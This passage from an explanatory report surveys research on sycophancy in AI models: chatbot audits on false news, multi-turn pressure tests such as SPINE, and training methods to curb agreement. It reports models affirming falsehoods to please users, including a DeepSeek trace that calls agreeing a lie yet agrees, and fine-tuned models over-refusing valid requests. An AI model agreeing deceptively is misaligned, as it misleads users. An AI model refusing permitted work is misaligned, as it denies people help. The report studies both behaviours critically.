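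The 58.2 per cent figure includes replies that only expressed doubt about the premise. Steering also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of 233 examination questions from 77.6 to 61.0 per cent. A plain instruction to check the user's facts produced a correction rate of 20.5 per cent without that loss of accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering had a smaller effect, raising the correction rate from 39.6 to 53.7 per cent, and the plain instruction did not help. The researchers measured correction only on false premises, so they cannot rule out that steering also makes a model challenge users who are right.

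### Why listeners let assumptions pass

Research on human conversation suggests a more general explanation. A speaker who says "My sister's train was late" takes it for granted that they have a sister. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Kissine and Pantazi write in *Pragmatic Accommodation* that nearly all accounts of presupposition share the idea that a sentence cannot count as true or false until its presupposition is satisfied. A listener who had never heard of the sister normally accepts her existence without comment and asks about the train. Accepting a presupposition in this way is called *accommodation*.

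Warstadt (2022), in *Presupposition Triggering Reflects Pragmatic Reasoning About Utterance Utility*, explains accommodation as reasoning about the speaker. Listeners assume that people try to say useful things, so they adjust their understanding to fit what the speaker takes for granted. This is mostly sensible, since people usually know basic facts about their lives, such as whether they have a sister, and conversation would be impractical if every assumption needed proof.

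But accommodation can let in a falsehood that nobody has asserted. The question about taking antibiotics before or after meals, for example, presents the timing as the only open point. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions, warns that presuppositions can easily introduce misinformation into the common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that speakers treat as shared. It cites a comparison in which language models were 77.5 per cent less likely than people to include clarifying questions and other grounding acts, which speakers use to check that they understand each other.

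People limit accommodation through *epistemic vigilance*, which means watching for error and deception, including by considering a speaker's motives. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) cite research suggesting that language models may have difficulty with such vigilance, and give sycophancy as one example. On this view, a model that leaves a false premise unchallenged is behaving as a cooperative listener normally does, but checking too little. This explanation doesn't require raters to prefer flattery, though training could still affect how much a model checks.

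Accommodation alone does not explain the results of Chen and colleagues. The phrase "when it first launched in 2008" presupposes the false date with or without a wrapper, yet the models corrected nearly all such premises in bare requests. A wrapper might encourage accommodation by presenting the user as a credible expert, but the background about the user had little effect by itself. The demands on the output had a larger effect, perhaps because they make a correction seem irrelevant to the job, much as a person taking dictation might let a wrong date pass.

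The account is a better fit for the differences between kinds of error. Qwen3.5 9B accepted 68.4 per cent of premises about products that do not exist, such as a model called GPT-6.5, but only 28.2 per cent of those that credited someone with the wrong achievement. Training data cannot cover everything released later, so a model has some reason to accept a user's claim about a new product, but much less reason to accept the false claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity.

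### Chatbots and false news

False claims in the news are harder for a model to detect, because a claim may have appeared after the model was trained, in which case the chatbot must rely on what it finds online. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims in circulation. It writes three prompts for each claim (Euronews, 2025). A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a malicious prompt is designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

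The table combines figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), Talbot and Olson (2025) in *AI False Claims Monitor*, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two August audits, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
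| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate of repeated falsehoods nearly doubled in a year, as NewsGuard emphasised, but the chatbots also debunked more claims because they had stopped declining to answer. Among replies that gave an answer, the share repeating a falsehood rose less sharply, from 26 to 35 per cent. The rate also jumped from 20 to 35 per cent between July and August 2025, probably more because of the choice of ten claims than because of any change in the chatbots.

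In NewsGuard's January 2026 audit, the chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026*). That is the latest audit for which NewsGuard's public summary gives an overall rate. NewsGuard ran another audit, of 11 chatbots, in May 2026 (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026*).

NewsGuard attributes the rise since 2024 to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they would once have declined and exposed them to unreliable sources. This is a different problem from deference to the user. In June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran, and six wrongly said yes. The question did not assume that the claim was true, and established newspapers had also published it, so the chatbots' sources are a more likely cause than deference to the user.

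An overall rate therefore mixes several faults. A false answer to a neutral prompt is an error, while a malicious prompt comes from someone misusing the chatbot, who may know that the claim is false. Only the leading prompts resemble a mistaken user's questions, and even then the chatbot may be repeating what it found online. The difference between the rates for leading and neutral prompts would be more informative than the overall rate.

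An audit of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, found that it repeated false claims about the war in Iran 50 per cent of the time in English and 56.6 per cent in French (Blachez, 2026, *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*). The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* gives a rate of 60 per cent for leading prompts, in which the user assumes the claim is true. That is at most about one reply in ten above the average, which is too small a gap, with only ten claims tested, to show that the user's assumption made a difference.

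NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. Billy Perrigo wrote in TIME in 2025 that the company sells data about news events to AI developers, who have more reason to buy it if their chatbots handle news badly. He also objected that 30 prompts per chatbot is a small sample and that some of the topics are obscure. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts by saying that real users have assumptions and agendas. That justifies including such prompts, but it does not show that an equal split among the three prompt types is realistic.

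NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard that left out malicious prompts. The test used one neutral and one leading question for each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. NewsGuard supplied the narratives and fact-checks and put the questions to six chatbots in July 2026, and NPR graded the replies. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the claims. All six challenged the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The first page of results from ordinary search engines failed to challenge falsehoods more often than the chatbots did.

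NPR counted a reply as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. One failed reply, from Meta AI, treated a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph. Google objected that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and that such questions are rare in normal use, but a reader who stops early would still be misinformed.

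Noticing a false premise also does not guarantee a correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, describes a test that slipped one false detail into multiple-choice questions about the day's news. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the falsehood in 80 per cent of cases but answered only 55 per cent correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78 per cent and answered 46 per cent correctly. Gemini therefore flagged the falsehood but still answered wrongly in at least 25 per cent of cases, and Claude in at least 32 per cent. This is more direct evidence of a gap between noticing and acting than the similarity of numbers inside Qwen3.5, though multiple-choice questions leave less room for a correction than an ordinary reply. Grok 4 flagged only 59 per cent but answered 70 per cent correctly, because its searches often found the right facts even when it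 had not noticed the false detail.

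## False claims repeated over a long conversation

A model that corrects a mistake in its first reply may still drop the correction if the user won't accept it. The audits of chatbots and false news judge one reply at a time, so they would miss this. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona (2026) tested for it by repeatedly telling models the same falsehood. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how their study, published in *Scientific Reports*, worked.

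### One statement, fifty times

The team wrote 100 false statements, mostly by altering well-known facts. Some were absurd, such as "Cheese is green", and others might fool a person, such as "Coffee stunts your growth". The team sent each statement 50 times in a row within one conversation, which gave 5,000 replies per model. Annotators who did not know which model had written a reply judged whether it affirmed or rejected the statement.

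GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood in 12.3 per cent of its replies and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1 per cent. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 stayed below 1.5 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.08 per cent, or 4 of 5,000 replies.

GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. In most conversations it rejected the statement throughout. In others it agreed from the start, switched rapidly between agreement and disagreement, or rejected the statement for a while and then began to switch. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) uses the term "conversational reverberation" for this instability. Repeating a sentence adds almost no evidence for it, so these reversals are hard to defend as reasonable updating.

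The percentages are less precise than they would be if the 5,000 replies were independent. All 50 replies to a statement come from one conversation, so a single conversation that goes wrong can add dozens of affirmations. The annotators also counted a reply as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood, so the percentages can include errors that are not agreement.

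The researchers measured how obscure each statement was by its number of Google results. Obscure statements made up 18 per cent of the prompts but 23.4 per cent of the affirmations, so the models affirmed them about 40 per cent more often than the rest. Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's announcement, that all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Yao and colleagues found that a user's claim overturns a model's answer more easily when the model is less sure of that answer, which may explain the difference.

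### Insults and second looks

In the second test, the user argued with the model over 33 prompts, moving from mild disagreement through severe argument to direct insults and occasionally restating the falsehood. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result, affirming the falsehood in 22.2 per cent of its replies. But many of these replies were sarcastic, and the annotators agreed less about its replies than about any other model's. A reply such as "Sure, squares have five sides, and I'm the Queen of England" would not show that a model had given in. Kelley attributes most of DeepSeek's result to this sarcasm, so the figure is weak evidence of how easily the model gave in.

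The third test checked whether the models could recognise their own errors. The researchers showed each model, in a new conversation, replies in which it had affirmed a falsehood during the first test. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every one. Ignorance therefore can't explain most of their earlier agreement, since they rejected the same falsehoods when no user was insisting on them.

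Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its errors, but it had made only four, whereas Gemini's rate in the first test corresponds to about 155 errors. Ranking the models by how well they corrected themselves would put the model with the fewest errors last, based on four replies that may all have come from one conversation.

### A user with a new argument every time

A user who disagrees with a chatbot usually gives reasons rather than repeating one sentence 50 times. In November 2026, the University of Cincinnati reported that its researchers and others at Texas A&M had presented work on such disagreements at EMNLP, a conference on language AI. The researchers found that a user who pushes enough can get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat (TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026)).

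*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same two universities, uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play a user who is confidently wrong and never concedes. After each reply from the model under test, the user picks one of 24 tactics and writes a new one-sentence argument. The tactics are plain disagreement and 23 fallacies, such as insisting that everybody knows something. The conversation ends when the tested model gives way or reaches its 25th reply.

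The researchers used 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had given in by a given reply. For the false facts, the totals include the few cases in the first column, where the model did not give the correct position at the start.

| Model | No correction in first reply | False fact, by reply 5 | By reply 10 | By reply 25 | Stereotype, by reply 5 | By reply 25 |
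|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

These rates are much higher than those of the older models in the Arizona study, but the comparison does not show that newer models are worse. Rodriguez and colleagues measured the share of replies that affirmed a falsehood, while Tang and colleagues measured the share of conversations with at least one such reply. The simulated user in *SPINE* also adapted its arguments to the model's replies.

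A cumulative total would also rise if every push had the same chance of success, so the rise alone does not show that persistence wears a model down. If *n*ₐ conversations are still going after reply *a* and *n*_b after reply *b*, the average chance that a single push succeeds is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n_b}{n_a}\right)^{1/(b-a)}$$

For Gemini on the false facts, this chance rose from about 15 per cent per push up to the fifth reply to 32 per cent over the next five. For Claude it fell from about 12 to 8 per cent, and was below 2 per cent over the last ten pushes. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek stayed roughly level up to the tenth reply and then became harder to move. Selection probably explains part of these declines, because the longest conversations are about the facts that the model defends best. Only Gemini's figures clearly suggest that resistance weakened as the conversation went on.

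### How much depends on the simulated user

The results also depend on how skilfully the user argues. Tang and colleagues repeated the false-fact test on DeepSeek with weaker forms of pressure. Under the full method, DeepSeek gave way in 92 per cent of conversations by the 25th reply. The rate fell to 75 per cent when a smaller model played the user, and to 81 per cent when the user had only four tactics to choose from. Fixed scripts from an earlier test, which stop at the fifth reply, made DeepSeek give way in 20 per cent of conversations, compared with 50 per cent by the same reply under the full method. A single percentage therefore cannot describe how firm a model is, and real users may be less persistent than any of these simulations.

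In another respect, the figures are too low. A reply counts as giving way only if the model states the falsehood as a general truth in its own words. If the model stops objecting and proceeds as if the falsehood were true, the judge gives it a lower score for strength of position but does not count this as giving way.

The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which also played the user and was one of the models tested. The researchers warn that this may bias Claude's own results. A human annotator judged 100 of the same cases without seeing Claude's verdicts and agreed with it on 88.

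Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning of models that show it, looking at the point where each model gave in. On the false facts, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 83 per cent of cases for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50 per cent for Claude. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user in its 12th reply. In its reasoning, it had described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but the reply did not include one.

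Tang and colleagues conclude that the models give in to please the user, not because they lack the correct fact. The traffic-light case supports this conclusion, but the percentages are weaker evidence, since a model could also mention the correct fact because it had begun to doubt it.

Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic. They weakened the model's position on 44.3 per cent of the turns that used them, compared with 25.6 per cent for appeals to credibility, 21.6 per cent for plain disagreement and 20.0 per cent for faulty logic. This resembles the effect of sadness on some of the warm models in the *Nature* study. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and if it tended to use emotional appeals when a model was already wavering, the comparison exaggerates their effect.

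### Holding a position without becoming cold

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that *SPINE* is close to continuous cross-examination. Their conversations are shorter, with five user messages and five replies, and cover everyday matters such as work, health and family. They also score sycophancy separately from how well a model acknowledges the user's feelings. In one example, a user believes that the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good model would say that the Earth is round and still take the humiliation seriously.

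In this test, the model should change its view when the user provides good evidence, but not when the user only asks for support. For example, a user might claim that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the user adds only that they need the model to take their side, the model should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If the user then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its view, and refusing to do so counts as a failure. Neither *SPINE* nor the Arizona study could detect this failure, because their users were always wrong.

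Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models. Under sustained pressure, the models either gave in or, when instructed to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. This is the closest these studies come to direct evidence of a conflict between being agreeable and correcting false claims. However, the researchers gave one blunt instruction to finished models, and training might have taught those models a better balance. They also built two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed, so the conversations are harder than a random sample would be.

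### What the model knows about the user

A long conversation gives the model information about the user, and many chatbots also store a profile or memories of earlier conversations. In their third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this information makes models agree when they shouldn't. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model talking to a particular fictional user. They gave the messages to 14 models with different material in front, such as a paragraph describing that user. The models wrote only the final reply, so no user disputed their answers.

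A matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different fictional user made little difference, so simply having a profile in the prompt doesn't explain the increase.

The team also tested the effect of length, using earlier conversations of about 32,000 tokens. The table gives the average change in inappropriate agreement compared with the message alone.

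| What came before the message | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a fictional user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

A long run of questions about mathematics, science and coding slightly lowered the rate at which the models agreed, so length alone did not make them more agreeable. Conversations that revealed details about a person raised the rate, even when that person was not the supposed author of the final message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a profile has less effect in a long conversation partly because it is further from the question, and partly because the conversation already contains much of the same information.

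Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent of those from users who welcomed it. The effect of a profile hardly varied with the stakes.

Shomik Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State reached a similar conclusion in a paper for CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. According to MIT News, they found that personalisation over long conversations often makes models more agreeable or makes them mirror the user's point of view. MIT News emphasises long conversations, whereas the Meta team measured the largest effect with a profile alone. These findings are compatible because chatbots also learn enough to write a user's profile through long conversations.

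Neither result measures how often models agree with false claims in real use. The Meta team's users were fictional, and each message was written to get agreement from a model that knew about that user. A real memory system may hold little that is relevant to the question. The experiment shows that a model can correct a message when it knows nothing about the user, but agree with the same message when it has that information. A test in an empty conversation would not reveal this difference.

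### The models of autumn 2026

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London reported that popular models abandon established climate facts when users push back (BusinessGreen, *'Sycophantic by design'*, 2026). The researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions the models had answered correctly. All 15 gave up a significant share of their answers, mostly at the first objection. But Illingworth points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) that the report names only two of the 15 and gives no results for individual models. The report therefore can't show whether newer models did better than older ones.

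Illingworth then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on three false claims about climate change in 27 conversations. He disagreed with the models, posed as an expert and cited invented evidence. One model gave in, and his title indicates that it was ChatGPT and that it did so after he claimed to be a scientist.

In another informal test, the presenter Mikah Sargent challenged GPT-6 three times on the capital of Australia and three times on whether 51 is a prime number. It kept the correct answer every time, even after he said he was frustrated and told it to admit he was right. When he asked about a dispute between two friends, it blamed the same friend whichever of them he claimed to be. But after he objected twice without adding any facts about the incident, it softened its verdict to "only slightly" (TWiT).

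Six successful refusals are weak evidence of progress. Early in *SPINE*, GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on about 6.5 per cent of pushes, and at that rate it would also have held through six pushes about two times in three. The answers to Sargent's questions were probably easier to defend, too. The University of Cincinnati said that AI companies had made substantial changes to address sycophancy since its researchers' study, and GPT-6 may well be firmer than its predecessors. Testing that would require harder facts and many more than three objections.

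### Why models differ so much

Models differ widely in nearly all of these studies. GPT-3.5 affirmed repeated falsehoods about 150 times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Meta experiment, the rate of inappropriate agreement without any profile ranged from 0.18 per cent in one model to 47.88 per cent in another. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit with more than 40,000 questions about films and novels. Claude was the most resistant to nudging, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time. Gemini and DeepSeek also gave in most often among the commercial models in *SPINE*, so the differences are less likely to be an accident of one test.

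As far as their developers have disclosed, all these models went through some form of preference-based training, yet the rates at which they agree with falsehoods vary widely. This is good evidence that a high rate is not an inevitable result of the method.

It does not refute the stronger claim that no training can make a model both agreeable and willing to correct users. A defender of that claim can reply that the firm models are less agreeable. Rodriguez and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and the Meta team did not measure how pleasant or supportive the models were, so their results can't rule this out. The defender can also point out that even the firmest model in *SPINE* gave way on 65 of 100 false facts.

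The results for stereotypes make that last point less persuasive. Under similar pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 held its position through all 25 replies on 79 per cent of the stereotypes but only 26 per cent of the false facts, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 80 and 35 per cent. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers explicitly train models not to endorse stereotypes but do not train them in a comparable way to defend facts against a persistent user. If this is right, developers could add that training. But Tang and colleagues did not test the explanation, and a stereotype may also be easier to reject than a mistake about how traffic lights work.

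Comparing finished models can't show which training choice made one affirm fewer falsehoods than another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 differ in size, training text, example answers, judges, reward models and much else, and their makers publish few of the details. The results for obscure statements suggest that better knowledge alone could make a model firmer, without any change in how it treats users. GPT-4o affirmed far fewer falsehoods than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI had changed many things between them, so even two models from one company are poor evidence.

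For a closer comparison, Tang and colleagues tested an OLMo 3 base model and the chat and reasoning versions trained from it, all the same size. The chat version gave way on 44 per cent of the stereotypes and the reasoning version on 62 per cent, but their rates on false facts were similar, at 90 and 88 per cent. Later training can therefore change how firm a model is about stereotypes, though the two versions differ in more than one step of that training. The comparison with the base model failed because, with only a prompt to make it behave like an assistant, it often got stuck repeating one reply. Whenever that reply contained the correct position, the judge scored it as standing firm.

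## Attempts to train models that are agreeable and still correct

If a model could not be agreeable while correcting users, training it to correct them would make it worse at something they value. It might refuse reasonable requests, reject users' correct claims, or become cold. Several teams have trained models to resist false claims and measured some of these effects. Few measured warmth, so their experiments mainly test whether a model can correct mistaken users and still be useful to everyone else.

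### Early attempts

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tried to teach models that a user's opinion does not make a claim true. In one training prompt, a 69-year-old Stanford professor disagrees that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the model has to say whether it agrees with the claim. The model should agree, whatever the professor thinks. The team left out claims that the model could not judge without seeing the user's opinion, because those would only have taught it to guess.

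They used this data to train Google's Flan-PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters. Earlier supervised fine-tuning had made the smallest model repeat users' opinions 26 per cent more often than its base model. After the new training, the models repeated users' opinions 4.7 to 10.0 per cent less often on Perez and colleagues' debatable questions, with no loss on standard benchmarks. The larger models also stopped agreeing when users endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but the smallest model came to agree every time.

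The arithmetic test contained no correct sums, so a model that rejected every sum would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this gap; they had tried adding correct sums, but the models could not reliably recognise them even when the user gave no opinion. Recognising that 49 + 48 is 97 is harder than rejecting an answer of 2 million.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, changed the reward instead. They trained a small classifier to read a reward model's internal activity and produce a sycophancy score *S*, which they subtracted from the ordinary reward *R*:

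$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

This is a practical penalty similar to the one that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived, but it does not require anyone to know which claims are false. The researchers set λ so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward. They then used the reward, with and without the penalty, to pick the best of up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. As the number of candidates rose, the comments picked with the original reward depended more on whether the user liked the poem, while those picked with the penalty depended on it less.

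Papadatos and Freedman did not train a chat model on the new reward, and they left its effect on answer quality to future work. Poems have no correct verdict, so the test cannot show whether the penalty discourages agreement with users who are right. Papadatos and Freedman also note that the earlier gains by Wei and colleagues were on questions about language research and did not extend to philosophy or politics.

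### Illogical requests about medicines

In *When helpfulness backfires*, the study behind Mass General Brigham's announcement, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write persuasive letters telling patients to switch between the brand-name and generic versions of a drug because of new side effects. The requests, which covered 50 drugs, made no sense because both names refer to the same drug, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen. The team's earlier work had shown that the models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but it refused only 21.

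Telling the models they were allowed to refuse helped the larger OpenAI models. GPT-4 then refused 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models hardly changed. The team then added a hint to recall how the brand and generic names were related. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 requests and explained why. Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o mini 31. Llama 3 8B also began to refuse, but mostly without identifying the error.

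The reminder reveals much of the answer. To use it, a developer would have to know in advance which mistake the user would make, and the researchers agree that this would not scale.

After fine-tuning, the models no longer needed hints. The team collected 300 replies that OpenAI's models had written with both hints, paired them with the original requests, and trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B to imitate them. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o mini refused all 100, up from 12 before training, and gave the correct reason in 79. Llama 3 8B refused 99, up from 30, and gave the correct reason in 70. The training also carried over to similar mistakes about singers, writers and places, such as treating a writer and their pseudonym as two people. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed.

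To check for over-correction, the researchers wrote 20 requests that a model should fulfil, half based on real drug recalls. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. The researchers say the training did not cause over-rejection, because the models still complied with most requests and explained their refusals by saying the request might be unrealistic.

That is a generous reading of refusal rates of 25 and 40 per cent, especially since the paper says the models refused more often than before training. A plausible explanation for refusing doesn't help someone who needs a notice about a real recall. The test is also too small to measure precisely how often the models wrongly refuse. With 20 requests, the true rate of compliance could be from about 53 to 89 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 39 to 78 per cent for Llama. One likely cause of the refusals is that refusal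 was the right response to all 300 training requests, so the models saw no similar request that they should have fulfilled.

### Correcting the mistake first

Refusing to answer is often the wrong response to a user's mistake. A student who asks for help with a half-finished calculation wants the right answer, even if one of its equations is wrong. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, added plausible but wrong equations to 400 mathematical problems. They scored each model only on the problems it had solved without the wrong equations, so a lack of mathematical knowledge explains little of the result.

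The wrong equations lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 98.0 to 85.6 per cent. Instructing the model to correct any misinformation raised it only to 88.2 per cent. Under the same instruction, the other seven models lost between 21 and 72 per cent of their original accuracy.

To find out when a correction helps, the researchers inserted corrections at different points in the written reasoning of small Llama models. Corrections worked best in the first tenth of the steps, before the model had built on the error. They therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,054 solutions that corrected the user's mistake in the first step.

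| Version of GPT-4o mini | Accuracy without wrong equations | Accuracy with wrong equations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 85.6% |
| Instructed to correct | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Fine-tuned and instructed | 95.7% | 95.7% |

Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy by 9.5 points on problems with wrong equations and lowered it by 2.7 points on the others. It therefore raises average accuracy only if more than about 22 per cent of problems contain a mistake (9.5*f* > 2.7(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction that do). Fine-tuning may be worthwhile in a tutoring service for struggling students, but not for users who rarely make such mistakes.

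The real loss may be smaller than 2.7 points. The scores cover only problems the original model had already solved once, so the fine-tuned model got no credit for solving others. However, every training example contained a mistake, and the error-free problems left out the wrong equations instead of correcting them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the fine-tuned model would respond to a student whose equations were right.

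### Why a test needs true claims

Suppose one model tells every user they are wrong and another agrees with everyone. A third corrects 80 per cent of false claims and accepts 95 per cent of true ones. The table shows how often each would respond correctly to three sets of claims.

| Model | All claims false | Half true | Nine in ten true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts everyone | 100% | 50% | 10% |
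| Agrees with everyone | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Corrects 80% of false claims, accepts 95% of true ones | 80% | 87.5% | 93.5% |

If a test includes only false claims, a model that disputes everything scores higher than a careful one, because it corrects 100 per cent of them and the careful model corrects 80 per cent. Adding true claims shows that the first model disputes those too, but an overall score can still mislead. If 90 per cent of users' claims are true, a model that always agrees scores 90 per cent. It is safer to report the correction rate and the share of true claims challenged separately. The difference between the two is zero for the model that disputes everything (100 − 100) and the model that always agrees (0 − 0), and 75 points for the careful model (80 − 5).

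Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested whether three models of about 7 billion parameters would reject a user's wrong answer and accept a right one. In the first test, the user's question included a wrong answer. In the second, the model had already answered wrongly, and the user suggested the right answer but added "I am not sure". The table gives the results for two of the models.

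| Method | Mistral: correct despite a wrong suggestion | Mistral: accepts a right suggestion | Qwen2.5: correct despite a wrong suggestion | Qwen2.5: accepts a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data, as in Wei and colleagues | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
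| SMART, the new method | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning on synthetic data made the models more resistant to wrong suggestions, but they then rejected most of the correct ones. Wei and colleagues had not been able to check for this effect. The paper does not report how often the models accepted correct suggestions without fine-tuning, so the nearest comparison is the step-by-step prompt. That comparison may exaggerate the drop in acceptance, since such prompts tend to make a model build on whatever the user has said.

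SMART did better on both tests. It is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards individual reasoning steps as well as the final answer. The researchers first have the model explore many lines of reasoning, with more branches where it is unsure what to write next. Each step then earns a reward equal to the uncertainty it removes:

$$r_t = H(Y \mid \text{steps before } t) - H(Y \mid \text{steps up to } t)$$

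Here *H* is the entropy of the model's possible answers *Y*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. If a step moves the model from an even split between two answers to 90 per cent confidence in one, the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the reward for that step is about 0.53. On its own, this reward would also encourage the model to become more confident in a wrong answer, but the model gets a further point only if its final answer is right.

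SMART caused small losses in coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Its gains depended partly on the wording used in training. When the researchers slightly rephrased the user's objection, the trained Llama 2 gave the right answer 38.9 per cent of the time, down from 51.6. SMART also needs training questions with known answers, which are rare for personal advice. Still, these models could resist wrong suggestions without rejecting right ones.

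### Pressure and evidence

A simple safeguard against teaching a model to always disagree is to train it on equal numbers of examples where the user is right and where the user is wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes preference data built this way from trivia questions. Each question has one prompt in which the user proposes a wrong answer and another in which the user proposes the right one. The preferred reply corrects the wrong answer and agrees with the right one.

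In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to withstand pressure also makes it ignore a user's evidence. When the model's first answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right one.

The team trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using separate data for each of four question sets. Training only against pressure often made the models less responsive to evidence. In the worst case, on a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 points less often but also corrected itself 54 points less often when shown a reference note. Training only on evidence could make a model less resistant to pressure. On mathematical questions, the same model used evidence 15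 points more often but gave in to pressure 12 points more often.

Training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The clearest success was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about obscure people and works, where it gave in to pressure 47 points less often, used reference notes 13.5 points more often, and became 5.6 points more accurate on plain questions. Joint training failed most clearly with Qwen3 8B, which had rarely given in before but did so more often afterwards on three of the four question sets.

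Ma and colleagues emphasise the trade-off, and they found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same components inside the models. But simply mixing the two kinds of example removed the conflict in nine of 16 cases, so the conflict is not inevitable. Mixing failed in the other seven cases, so it is not a reliable solution.

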